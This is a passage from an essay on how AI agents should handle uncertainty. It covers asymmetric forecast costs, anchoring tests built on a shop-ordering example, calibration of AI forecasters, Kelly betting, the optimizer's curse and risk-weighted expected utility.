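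They applied it to 108 forecasters of growth in US output. Ninety had predicted too little growth on average. Under equal costs, 29 of the 108 failed a simple test for bias at the 5% level, while about five would be expected to fail by chance. They then tested whether forecasters had made good use of available information, such as their own past errors. Under equal costs, between 19 and 56 failed, depending on the information. When α could vary, failures fell close to the level expected by chance for most sets of information; for two sets, they fell to seven and five. Most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, predicting too much growth costs one and a half times as much as predicting too little, which is not an extreme assumption.

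In *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, Capistrán Carmona (2005) found that staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, predicted too little inflation before Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, and about half a percentage point too much afterwards. Earlier researchers had called the forecasts unbiased because their data, which ran to 1991, covered both periods and the two errors cancelled out. The best-fitting α was 0.25 for the years before Volcker, which weights under-predicting inflation a third as heavily as over-predicting it, and 0.80 for the years from Volcker on, which weights it four times as heavily.

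Once he allowed for those costs, Capistrán Carmona could no longer reject the hypothesis that the staff used their information well. He also considered whether the bias arose because they were slow to learn how the economy worked. Errors from slow learning should fade, but this bias lasted almost twenty years after Volcker's appointment, and learning doesn't easily explain why it changed sign so suddenly.

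### Whether some cost can excuse any choice

If researchers choose the costs after seeing the behaviour, almost any bias can look like caution. The method partly prevents this by requiring the same α to fit everything the forecaster knew.

Suppose an agent has a smooth forecast, and its orders cover demand in 99% of the weeks that follow high sales but only 70% of the weeks that follow low sales. Covering demand 99% of the time makes sense if a shortage costs 99 times as much as a surplus, and covering it 70% of the time makes sense if a shortage costs about 2.3 times as much. No fixed pair of costs explains both rates. An agent that reorders last week's sales would produce this pattern wherever unusually high or low sales tend to be followed by more typical ones.

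With small samples, the defence is weak. Elliott and colleagues warn that passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster is rational, since their records on individuals were short. An actual error can also offset the effect of uneven costs and make the forecasts look unbiased. In Capistrán Carmona's simulations, his test could generally catch irrational forecasts, but when α was 0.8 it missed errors in one direction with 100 observations and caught them with 500. The Federal Reserve data from Volcker on had 76 observations for each forecast horizon. He used several kinds of information to compensate, which helps, but the result is still weaker than a clean pass would suggest.

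Later work also casts doubt on whether the bank's inferred costs are stable. Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the estimates over moving windows and found that the asymmetry changed in both size and direction. Policymakers' aims may have changed that often, but a researcher who lets the costs vary between windows can explain many more errors as hedging. Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and Federal Reserve Forecasts*, object that earlier studies examined each forecast separately, as if policymakers valued them independently. Patton and Timmermann showed that a researcher can test rationality without knowing the costs, but only by assuming more about how the data arise.

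A better answer to the objection is to establish the costs from evidence independent of the choices they are meant to justify. For the Federal Reserve, such evidence is thin and inconsistent. Capistrán Carmona quotes Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman, who recalled that a central bank draws more political criticism for tightening early against inflation than for easing early against unemployment. On its own, this would make over-predicting inflation the worse mistake, but the estimate for Blinder's period implies that under-predicting it was worse.

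A small comparison by Elliott and colleagues is more encouraging. They expected academics to have less reason than business economists to favour one kind of error. They tested the hypothesis that forecasts were rational and that errors in either direction were equally costly. They rejected it for six of fifteen forecasters in banking, one of twelve in industry and none of the six academics. The groups are too small to be conclusive, and the researchers call for data on the actual costs of forecast errors.

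Telling hedging from anchoring is much easier with an AI agent, because the principal can state the costs beforehand. In Deb and Krishnan's simulated import business, the rules set the cost of a missing unit at $20. If an agent believes the true cost is higher, perhaps because disappointed customers won't return, it should tell the principal before ordering, so that the principal can change the figure. If it mentions lost customers only after someone questions its order, nobody can check that reason.

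### Changing the present and swapping the costs

A tester who controls the costs and knows the forecast can tell a hedging agent from an anchored one with a few orders. The forecast stays at 90% for 60 units and 10% for 100, and the tester changes only the shop's current sales. A hedging agent orders 100 whether current sales are 100 or 60, because they don't enter the calculation once the forecast is fixed. An anchored agent orders 100 when current sales are 100 and 60 when they are 60.

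The tester can then swap the two unit costs, so that a missing unit costs $1 and a leftover costs $20. Ordering 60 now has an expected cost of 0.1 × 40 × $1 = $4, and ordering 100 has an expected cost of 0.9 × 40 × $20 = $720. The hedging agent therefore cuts its order to 60, while the anchored agent keeps ordering 100 if that is what the shop is selling now.

| Current sales | Cost per unit short / left over | Hedging agent orders | Anchored agent orders |
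|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 / $1 | 100 (expected cost $36) | 100 ($36) |
| 60 | $20 / $1 | 100 ($36) | 60 ($80) |
| 100 | $1 / $20 | 60 ($4) | 100 ($720) |
| 60 | $1 / $20 | 60 ($4) | 60 ($4) |

In half of these cases the two agents place the same order, so a tester who used only those two could not tell the agents apart. Anchoring can also be partial. An agent that always orders halfway between current sales and the best order would order 80 units when the two differ, at an expected cost of $58 with the original prices and $362 with the swapped ones.

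The tester needs to make sure the forecast stays fixed. Current sales are normally evidence about next week's sales, so an agent that sees 60 today may reasonably become more confident of 60. If its confidence rises to 97%, ordering 60 is correct at the original prices and shows no anchoring. One solution is to make next week's demand independent of current sales. For example, the shop might have a single customer next week, who will take 60 units with a 90% chance and 100 with a 10% chance. The tester should still ask for the agent's forecast in each version, since the agent may not have accepted the stated one.

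Changing current sales doesn't expose every faulty agent. An agent that has learned to avoid shortages regardless of cost will order 100 in all four cases. It looks like a hedging agent until the costs are swapped, when it pays $720 instead of $4. An agent that responds to the costs but ignores the probabilities, ordering the largest plausible amount whenever shortages cost more, would pass all four cases. The tester can catch it by keeping sales and costs at their original values and raising the chance of a drop to 97%, at which point the hedging agent cuts its order to 60.

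### Good reasons to stay put

An agent may stay with the present because changing course is expensive, not because it is anchored. Suppose the shop has a standing order for 60 units and the supplier charges $50 to alter it. At the original prices, raising the order to 100 saves $44 a week on average, so the agent should leave the order alone if the change would apply for only one week. If the forecast and costs will be the same for two weeks, the change saves $88 and is worth the fee. A switching cost justifies staying only if it exceeds the expected savings, so the $50 fee wouldn't justify passing up the $716 the agent could save after the costs swap.

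Truman Bewley offered a different defence of inertia in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). His decision-maker has a range of probabilities instead of one, and may be unable to rank two options because each is better under some of those probabilities. Economists call such preferences incomplete. Bewley also assumed that the decision-maker leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every probability in the range.

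Suppose the ordering agent knows only that the chance of a drop is between 85% and 97%. At 85%, ordering 60 has an expected cost of $120 and ordering 100 has an expected cost of $34. At 97%, ordering 60 costs $24 and ordering 100 costs $38.80. Neither order is cheaper across the whole range, so Bewley's agent would keep whichever of the two was already its standing order. Changing only the standing order would therefore change its choice, which would make it look anchored on the present.

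Swapping the costs distinguishes Bewley's agent from the anchored one. For every probability in the range, ordering 60 then has an expected cost of at most $6, and ordering 100 at least $680, so Bewley's agent switches to 60 while the anchored agent stays at 100. Bewley's defence of staying is also unavailable to an agent that states a flat 90% and gives no sign of doubting it. Even if an agent really has a range of probabilities, incomplete preferences permit it to stay but don't require it to. Bewley uses an extra assumption to favour the status quo.

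In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to challenge a preference for the status quo. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower some quantity should explain why its present level is about the best available. Otherwise there is reason to suspect status quo bias. At the original prices, an agent that refuses to move its order from 100 to either 60 or 140 can explain why. Cutting the order risks expensive shortages, and demand can't exceed 100, so any extra units would be left over. After the costs of shortages and leftovers swap, the agent has no good explanation for refusing to go down to 60.

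Bostrom and Ord accept that the transition itself can make a change in either direction worse than no change, and they designed a second version of the test for such cases. In their example, a poison in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe, permanent treatment can offset the damage. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless people take steps to reduce it. Someone who wouldn't take those steps has accepted the higher level, along with the disruption of getting used to it, and can no longer cite that disruption as a decisive reason against raising intelligence in the first place.

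Their test shifts the burden of explanation, which is often the most anyone can do in ethics, where people disagree about what counts as a cost. Someone testing an ordering agent can go further by setting the fee for changing the order to zero. If the agent still follows current sales, the fee wasn't its reason for doing so.

### What language models do with an anchor

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models. The anchoring experiment used gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that is well behind the best of late 2026. On general knowledge questions, the model's median anchoring index was exactly 0, compared with about 0.49 for people. On questions about invented quantities, such as those involving made-up commodities, the median ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor.

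Bose points out that repeating the anchor may have been reasonable, because the prompt contained no other information about the invented quantities. Similarly, if an ordering agent knows only that the shop sold 100 units last week, ordering about 100 may be a fair guess. Anchoring on the present becomes an error when the agent also has a forecast that differs from current sales. The experiment didn't test that case, or questions on which the model had partial knowledge, where people typically compromise between what they know and the anchor.

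The same model showed no sunk-cost effect, the human tendency to continue a project because of money already spent on it. In people, mentioning the earlier investment raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. For the model, the difference was zero in nine of twelve conditions and at most two points in the other three. This is evidence against a general attachment to existing projects, but the prompts stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. An agent that has to use its own forecast to work out whether changing course is better faces a harder task.

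How a tester describes an experiment can matter as much as its content. Bose tested whether the model chose differently when the same outcomes were presented as gains or as losses. There was almost no effect when the prompt presented the task as routine, but the gap between the two versions rose to 62 percentage points when the prompt named the effect under study. A tester who wants to know how an agent orders stock should therefore present each version as an ordinary order and leave out the word "anchoring".

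## When the agent's confidence cannot be taken at face value

An agent that says it is 99% sure demand will drop, but is right only 90% of the time, will order 60 units for the shop instead of 100. The smaller order costs $800 in a week when demand doesn't drop, so the agent expects it to cost an average of 0.01 × $800 = $8 a week. The actual average is 0.10 × $800 = $80, whereas ordering 100 would have cost an average of $36.

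The same nine-point error can be harmless at lower confidence levels. An agent that is 79% confident but right 70% of the time orders 100 either way, because both figures are below the cost threshold of about 95.2%. With equal costs, the agent that is 99% confident would be right to order 60 even if the true probability were 90%. Very uneven costs move the threshold close to certainty, where small differences in confidence matter more because going from 99% to 99.9%, for example, divides the chance of error by ten.

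Understating confidence near the threshold is costly too. An agent that says it is 90% confident but is right 99% of the time orders 100 at an average cost of $39.60, while ordering 60 would have cost $8 on average.

### Good scores can hide bad certainties

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable forecasts are near certainty. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built from language models, calculates that raising a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the Brier score by only 0.000024. Yet the stated chance of error falls from one in 200 to one in 1,000, so a risk-neutral principal who would lose $1 million if the forecast were wrong should pay up to $5,000 for full protection at 99.5% but only $1,000 at 99.9%.

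False certainty is almost as hard to detect from the scores. Suppose an agent assigns 99% to a tenth of its forecasts, but only 90% of those come true, and the rest of its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The overclaiming adds 0.09², or 0.0081, to the expected Brier score of those forecasts, but only about 0.0008 to the overall average. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of 1,417 questions that can detect differences of 0.004 between forecasters. That threshold is about five times the difference the overclaiming makes, so the benchmark would not reliably detect it.

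A correction that improves forecasts on average can still be dangerous near a threshold. *AIA Forecaster* corrected forecasts that clustered too far from 0 and 1 by multiplying the logarithm of each forecast's odds by about 1.73. This improved the average Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, with the largest gains on forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. The same correction turns 90% into 97.8% and would push any forecast above about 85% past the ordering agent's threshold. The better average doesn't show that those forecasts should have been raised.

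*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) warns that weather forecasts can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for extremes, so it applies a stricter test called "tail calibration". This requires that extremes occur as often as the forecasts imply and that their severity, when they occur, matches the forecast range. A shop with occasional surges in demand would need both, since its losses depend on how often surges come and how large they are.

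### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

An agent can reach 99.9% by a calculation that is correct on its own assumptions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the event that the agent thinks unlikely and A the statement that its reasoning is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

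Here P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Take the agent that wants to delete an apparently abandoned database. Its access logs show no use, and if the logs are complete, there is only a 0.1% chance that somebody still uses the database. But there is a 5% chance that the logs miss one kind of access. In that case they are no evidence at all, and the chance of use is 50%. Overall, the chance that somebody uses the database is:

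0.001 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%

The second term accounts for about 96% of the risk, so studying the same logs more closely would barely reduce it. Cutting the 0.1% to 0.01% would lower the total only from 2.6% to 2.5%.

At 99.9% confidence, deleting the database at once is slightly better than waiting a week, but at 97.4%, waiting is worth about $120 more. This assumes that waiting would reveal any users independently of the logs, for instance because the agent announces the deletion and they object. If the agent only watches the same incomplete logs for another week, it won't learn whether the database has users the logs don't record.

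Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks in general, extra doubt might lower the estimate as easily as raise it. But when the calculated risk is very close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The formula matters much less for moderate risks. With the same 5% chance that the calculation is flawed and 50% risk if it is, a calculated risk of 10% rises only to 12%.

### Where the two numbers could come from

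Ord and colleagues use records of human error to estimate the chance that the reasoning is unsound. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals faced the same scrutiny as leading ones, and they treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. Hospital studies found that staff made dosing errors about 1–2% of the times they gave a drug. Based on such figures, Ord and colleagues consider one error per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess.

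Small chances of error add up over a long argument. In one safety analysis of a particle collider, an argument of around 30 steps put the yearly risk of a particular disaster below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being unsound, which is far larger than the risk it estimated. An agent that takes 50 steps, with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake at each, has about a 5% chance of making at least one.

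Ord and colleagues also suggest estimating separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is, and whether the calculations are correct. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Even a conservative plan based on the top of the predicted range would have underestimated the yield by almost half.

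For an AI agent, the most relevant evidence is how often its own reasoning has failed on similar tasks. Rerunning the agent gives some indication of this. Liptay and colleagues ran an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 38% of them, its forecasts fell on both sides of 50%, so a single run could be seriously misleading. But agreement between runs doesn't prove much, because all eight runs can share the same mistake. On another 45% of the questions, all eight were on the wrong side, though the researchers had selected hard questions and some of the outcomes may simply have been surprising.

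Independent arguments are more valuable. If two arguments for the same conclusion each have a 5% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is only 0.25%.

The remaining number, the chance of X if the reasoning is unsound, is the hardest to set. A sensible starting point is what the agent would believe without the argument. If half of the databases that looked abandoned in the past turned out to be in use, 50% is reasonable, and if only one in twenty did, 5% is. The agent often doesn't need a precise answer. With a calculated risk of 0.1%, the choice between deleting and waiting looks like this:

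| Chance the reasoning is unsound | Chance of use if it is unsound | Overall chance of use | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.15% | Delete now |
| 1% | 50% | 0.60% | Wait |
| 5% | 5% | 0.35% | Wait |
| 5% | 50% | 2.6% | Wait |
| 10% | 5% | 0.59% | Wait |
| 10% | 50% | 5.1% | Wait |

The overall risk varies more than thirtyfold, but waiting is better in every row except the first. When plausible estimates lead to different actions, an agent can apply a worst-case rule to the whole range instead of settling on one estimate.

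### Choosing the best estimate selects for error

Agents also become overconfident by comparing options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose each of three suppliers would save the shop exactly $100 a week, and the agent's estimates have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20. The highest of the three estimates will average about $117, because the agent picks the supplier it has overrated the most.

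The effect weakens when the options really differ. If the true savings are $20 apart, the average disappointment falls from $17 to about $11, and if they are $60 apart, it falls to about $1. These amounts follow from figures that Smith and Winkler (2007) published in a correction, because an error in their original simulation had understated the disappointment in the $20 case by more than half.

The same thing happens when an agent searches for actions that look safe. If it scans 1,000 databases and deletes those it is more than 99.8% sure are unused, it is especially likely to delete any it is overconfident about.

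The Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the agent would expect before examining that particular option. When the prior and the errors are both normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is:

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of true values across options of this kind, and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. If suppliers save $100 on average, and s and e are both $20, w is one half. The agent should then cut an estimate of $140 to $120.

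The adjustment can also change which option looks best. Suppose one supplier has an estimate of $115 from a long record, with an error of $10, and another has an estimate of $140 from a few deliveries, with an error of $40. The adjusted estimates are $112 and $108, so the first supplier is the better choice, although it looked $25 worse before the adjustment.

Choosing the highest adjusted estimate no longer leads to disappointment on average, provided the prior and the error sizes are right. Even then, a supplier that really is exceptional will be marked down along with those whose estimates were high by luck. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical analysis, which can estimate the prior from the group of options itself.

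### How good AI forecasts are

On average, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce (p = 0.935). They had led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

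The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result from July 2026. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, although the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024. On questions taken from prediction markets, however, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters beat the market price it was given once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. This correction is needed because the best of 527 scores is probably partly due to luck, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

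Forecasters can also tie on average while making different kinds of error. In the spring contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Results for near-certain events are less encouraging. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models with market prices on 150 questions, at five points in each market's life. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a squared error 30% lower than the market's when the price was close to 50%, but about 1.7 times the market's when the price was above 90% or below 10%. Part of this gap arises because near-certain markets usually have very little error, so even small misses look large in comparison. But in the 81 cases where the model strongly disagreed with a near-certain market, it was closer to the truth only about 20% of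 the time. An agent that strongly disagrees with a near-certain consensus therefore has reason to check its work before acting.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports that five models were wrong in 15% to 32% of the cases where they gave more than 90% confidence. The models are now a year old and had no web search. The questions asked for the probability of "yes", but some models seem to have given their confidence in whichever answer they chose. GPT-5.2, for example, gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions, although 60% of the answers were "no". The study is better evidence that these models were overconfident than of how overconfident they were.

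Newer agents can be well calibrated on average. In Liptay and colleagues' benchmark, the calibration part of the Opus 4.6 agent's Brier score was 0.005, which corresponds to a typical gap of about seven percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. That gap rarely matters at 60%, but at 97% it could change the shop's order. Their own, more accurate system reduced the figure to 0.002. The ways the forecast might be wrong were among the three most prominent features in 38% of its explanations, compared with under 10% of the Opus agent's.

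A model that is well calibrated in one subject may be poorly calibrated in another. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 25 questions per subject without giving it news articles. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 9 percentage points in geopolitics and 26 in sport. More information could also make a model's predictions worse. One model correctly predicted, with 85% confidence, that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it predicted with 65% confidence that they would.

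Some errors come from too little confidence in good reasoning. In FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, an Opus 4.6 agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto, even though it had identified the route by which this later happened and a precedent for it. In FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize*, the same kind of agent gave a 3% chance that Israel and Lebanon would announce direct negotiations. It had pictured formal peace talks, but the question also covered the lower-level meeting that took place.

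An agent that gives an event a 3% chance is also 97% confident that it won't happen. Someone who skipped a precaution because of that forecast would have been harmed by the agent's overconfidence, even if the agent thought it was being cautious. These cases come from audits of the agent's worst forecasts, so they show how such errors arise but not how common they are.

### Hedging twice against the same doubt

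Once an agent has lowered its confidence to allow for unsound reasoning, it should compare the lower figure with the ordinary cost threshold. Suppose the ordering agent calculates a 99.9% chance of a drop. If it allows a 5% chance that its reasoning is unsound, and a 50% chance of a drop in that case, the same figures used in the database example, its confidence falls to 97.4%. The agent should still order 60, because the expected cost is $20.76, compared with $38.96 for ordering 100.

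If the agent applies the correction again, its estimated chance of error rises from 2.6% to about 5.0%. The larger order becomes cheaper above 4.8%, so the agent orders 100. According to the once-corrected forecast, the second correction costs the shop $18.20 a week and protects against no risk that the first didn't already cover.

It is easy to count the same doubt twice by accident when several people or programs share a decision. A forecasting program might lower its probabilities because its model could be wrong, and the program that places orders might then require extra confidence for the same reason. This duplication is hidden unless the forecast comes with a record of the corrections already made. Double counting can also happen when a correction is based on past results. If predictions an agent made with 99% confidence came true 90% of the time, that 90% already includes the occasions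 when its reasoning was unsound. Applying Ord and colleagues' formula to the 90% would count those occasions twice.

An agent can also adjust a forecast too far because it doubts its own estimate. In October 2025, an Opus 4.6 agent forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. According to FutureSearch, it multiplied primary turnout by the historical ratio of general-election to primary turnout and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and gave a 25% chance. If the ratio was as likely to be too low as too high, the chance should have stayed above 50%, however unstable the ratio was. Turnout was over 2 million. Liptay and colleagues' expert reviewers list retreating from a good forecast to a more conservative one, as the agent did here, among its recurring errors.

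A further margin is justified when it addresses a doubt that the agent's corrected confidence doesn't already cover. The agent may have corrected its confidence using results from ordinary weeks but now be predicting for a holiday. It may suspect that a shortage costs more than the stated $20 a unit, in which case it should adjust the cost, not the probability. Or the shop may be unable to survive an $800 loss.

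## Ruin, risk aversion and how much to stake

Suppose an agent is 97% sure that demand will drop. Ordering 60 units instead of 100 saves the shop $40 if the agent is right and loses $800 if it is wrong, for an average saving of $14.80 a week. But a shop with $500 in the bank can't survive an $800 loss, so the smaller order also brings a 3% chance of closing that week. If the shop faced that risk every week for a year, its chance of staying open would be 0.97⁵², or about 21%.

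Closing the shop also ends its later profits, so the loss is larger than $800. A 3% chance of closure outweighs the weekly saving if those profits are worth more than $14.80/0.03, or about $493. An owner who cares only about the average result should therefore still order 100, as long as the shop's ordinary profits can cover the frequent $40 losses.

### Diminishing utility

A loss that the shop survives can still hurt more than its size suggests. Economists use "utility" to mean how much an outcome is worth to a particular person, and for most people each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Economists often assume that utility is the logarithm of wealth, which makes falling from $1,000 to $500 as bad as falling from $500 to $250.

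Bhattacharjya and Marinescu measure a gamble by its certain equivalent, the sure amount the agent would value equally. For a shop with $1,000, logarithmic utility and 97% confidence, ordering 60 is as bad as a sure loss of about $47, nearly twice its average cost. Ordering 100 is as bad as a sure loss of about $39, so the shop should hedge. If the shop had $10,000 instead, ordering 60 would be only as bad as a sure loss of about $25, and would be the better choice. The shop should switch from ordering 100 to ordering 60 once its wealth exceeds about $1,200.

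In one of Bhattacharjya and Marinescu's examples, two players toss a coin to decide whether to fence or play golf, and the loser of the game pays the winner $1,000. One player has a 90% chance of winning at fencing and a 30% chance at golf, for an average gain of $200. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu assume this player is equally averse to risk at every level of wealth, which makes the game worth only about $36 to the player. If the two also agree to play the other sport, the two games together are worth about $130 more than they are when valued separately, because the toss no longer matters.

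### The Kelly stake

Suppose an agent can repeatedly take the same favourable bet with its principal's money. Maximizing expected wealth would mean staking everything each time. If the bet pays even odds and has a 60% chance of winning, this multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 per bet, but after ten bets there is a 99.4% chance that nothing is left.

John Kelly proposed a different aim in 1956, which was to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Let p be the chance of winning, r the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins, and f the fraction of wealth staked. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + rf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Wealth after many bets is a product of these factors, so its logarithm is a sum. As *Optimal Betting* (2025) notes, the law of large numbers then applies, and the average growth per bet settles at:

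g(f) = p × ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Growth is highest where a slightly larger stake would neither raise nor lower it:

pr / (1 + rf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

If the result is zero or negative, the agent shouldn't bet. The same stake maximizes expected utility on a single bet for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

At even odds, r is 1 and the stake is 2p − 1. An agent that believes p is 0.60 stakes 20% of its wealth. If p is really 0.55, the right stake is 10%, so a five-point error in the probability doubles the stake.

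| True chance of winning | Growth per bet, staking 10% | Growth per bet, staking 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 55% | 0.5% | about 0 |
| 50% | −0.5% | −2.0% |

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) approximates growth as 2aδ − a²/2 for a small stake a and a true chance of winning of 0.5 + δ. The gain rises in proportion to the stake, but the loss from volatility rises with its square, so growth falls to zero at double the best stake.

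This problem doesn't show up in average wealth. If the true chance is 55%, a bettor who stakes 20% multiplies expected wealth by 1.02 with each bet, so the average after 100 bets is about 7.2 times the starting sum. But a bettor who wins 55 of the 100, the typical number, ends up with slightly less than the starting sum. The average is high because of a few very lucky sequences.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test in which AI agents bet on football, treats growth as a comparison between the agent and the market. For a bettor who follows Kelly's rule at fair odds, growth is positive only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the odds. Here the odds imply 50%, the agent believes 60% and the true probability is 55%. The agent is right that the bet is favourable, but its wealth doesn't grow because its estimate is no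 closer to the truth than the market's.

### Staking less than the formula

Many bettors stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, such as half. If the agent's 60% estimate is correct, halving the stake to 10% still gives about three-quarters of the maximum growth. If the true probability is 55%, the full stake gives no growth, while the half stake gives 0.5% per bet. Fractional Kelly therefore hedges against errors in p while giving up fairly little growth. Grady and colleagues say that William Benter, who ran a computer-based betting operation on Hong Kong horse races, used it for this reason.

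Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, compared standard Kelly betting with methods that allow for errors in the probability estimates. A method that guards against unfavourable errors earned the best returns and wagered much less than standard Kelly.

The noisier the estimate, the more the agent should cut its stake. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives the fraction of the full Kelly stake to bet as s²/(s² + τ²), where s is the spread of true advantages across bets of this kind and τ is the spread of the estimation error. The same factor corrects for the optimizer's curse, so if s and τ are equal, half Kelly on the raw estimate is the same as full Kelly on the corrected one. An agent that corrects its 60% to 55% and then also halves its stake has adjusted for the same error twice. It stakes 5% instead of 10%, and if the true probability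 is 55%, its growth falls from 0.50% to 0.38% per bet.

Kelly stakes can also be too small. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2017) shows that the rule can set the stake at zero when the assumed distribution has no limit on possible losses. Any stake then has some chance of wiping out the bettor, and because the rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, it treats ruin as infinitely bad, however improbable. An agent that uses the rule with such a distribution may turn down an excellent bet because of a loss that could not actually occur.

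The economist Paul Samuelson objected to maximizing the geometric mean as a goal, notably in a 1971 paper that called it a "fallacy". He accepted that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who always stakes a different fraction, if both play for long enough. But that doesn't mean everyone should prefer the Kelly stake, because someone may care more about the unlucky sequences in which it does badly, or about the rare ones in which a larger stake wins far more.

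For example, a person whose utility is minus one divided by wealth is more averse to risk than someone with logarithmic utility. At even odds and a 60% chance of winning, this person's best stake is about 10.1%, however often they can repeat the bet. That is almost exactly half Kelly, but because of risk aversion rather than doubt about the 60%. Samuelson's objection seems right to me, but it doesn't change the table above, because a person with any of these utilities would want to know that p was 0.55.

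### Risk-weighted expected utility

In expected utility theory, the only source of caution is the declining value of extra money or other goods. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in a 2013 book that a rational person can be cautious for another reason, and Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends the theory against two critics. Her case has four premises:

1. Rational choice means picking good means to one's ends, which requires utilities for the outcomes and probabilities for the events.
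2. Utilities and probabilities leave a further question open, which is how far to give up a chance of something excellent to secure something acceptable. People who agree on every utility and probability can reasonably answer it differently.
3. The answer concerns the gamble as a whole, including its worst case and its spread, so utilities for single outcomes can't express it.
4. A risk function, r, can express it. It converts the probability of doing at least so well into the weight that this improvement receives.

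She concludes that a rational person maximizes risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the formula is:

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious. A coin toss for 100 units of utility or nothing is then worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25, so the person would prefer a sure 30, even though the toss has an expected utility of 50. With more than two outcomes, each step up from the worst outcome gets its own weight. A gamble with a 30% chance of 3, a 30% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 6 is worth 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14, while its expected utility is 4.8.

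If each dollar counts equally, this risk function raises the cost threshold for the shop's order from about 95.2% to 97.5%. At 97% confidence, the risk-weighted cost of ordering 60 is $800 × (1 − 0.97²), or about $47, and that of ordering 100 is about $40. The shop's wealth makes no difference, unlike with logarithmic utility.

The best-known evidence for such attitudes comes from two choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people take the certain million in the first and try for $5 million in the second.

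No set of utilities makes both choices maximize expected utility. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires $5 million to be worth less than 1.1 times as much as $1 million, and the second requires it to be worth more than that. With r(p) = p², both choices make sense if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million.

### The independence axiom and choices over time

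Expected utility theorists object that these choices violate the independence axiom, under which people should ignore whatever two options have in common. In 89% of cases, both options in Allais's first choice pay $1 million, and both options in his second pay nothing. Without those cases, the two choices are identical. Buchak replies that the common part matters because it affects what the whole gamble guarantees. She argues that anyone who insists part of a gamble has the same value in every setting is assuming the point in dispute.

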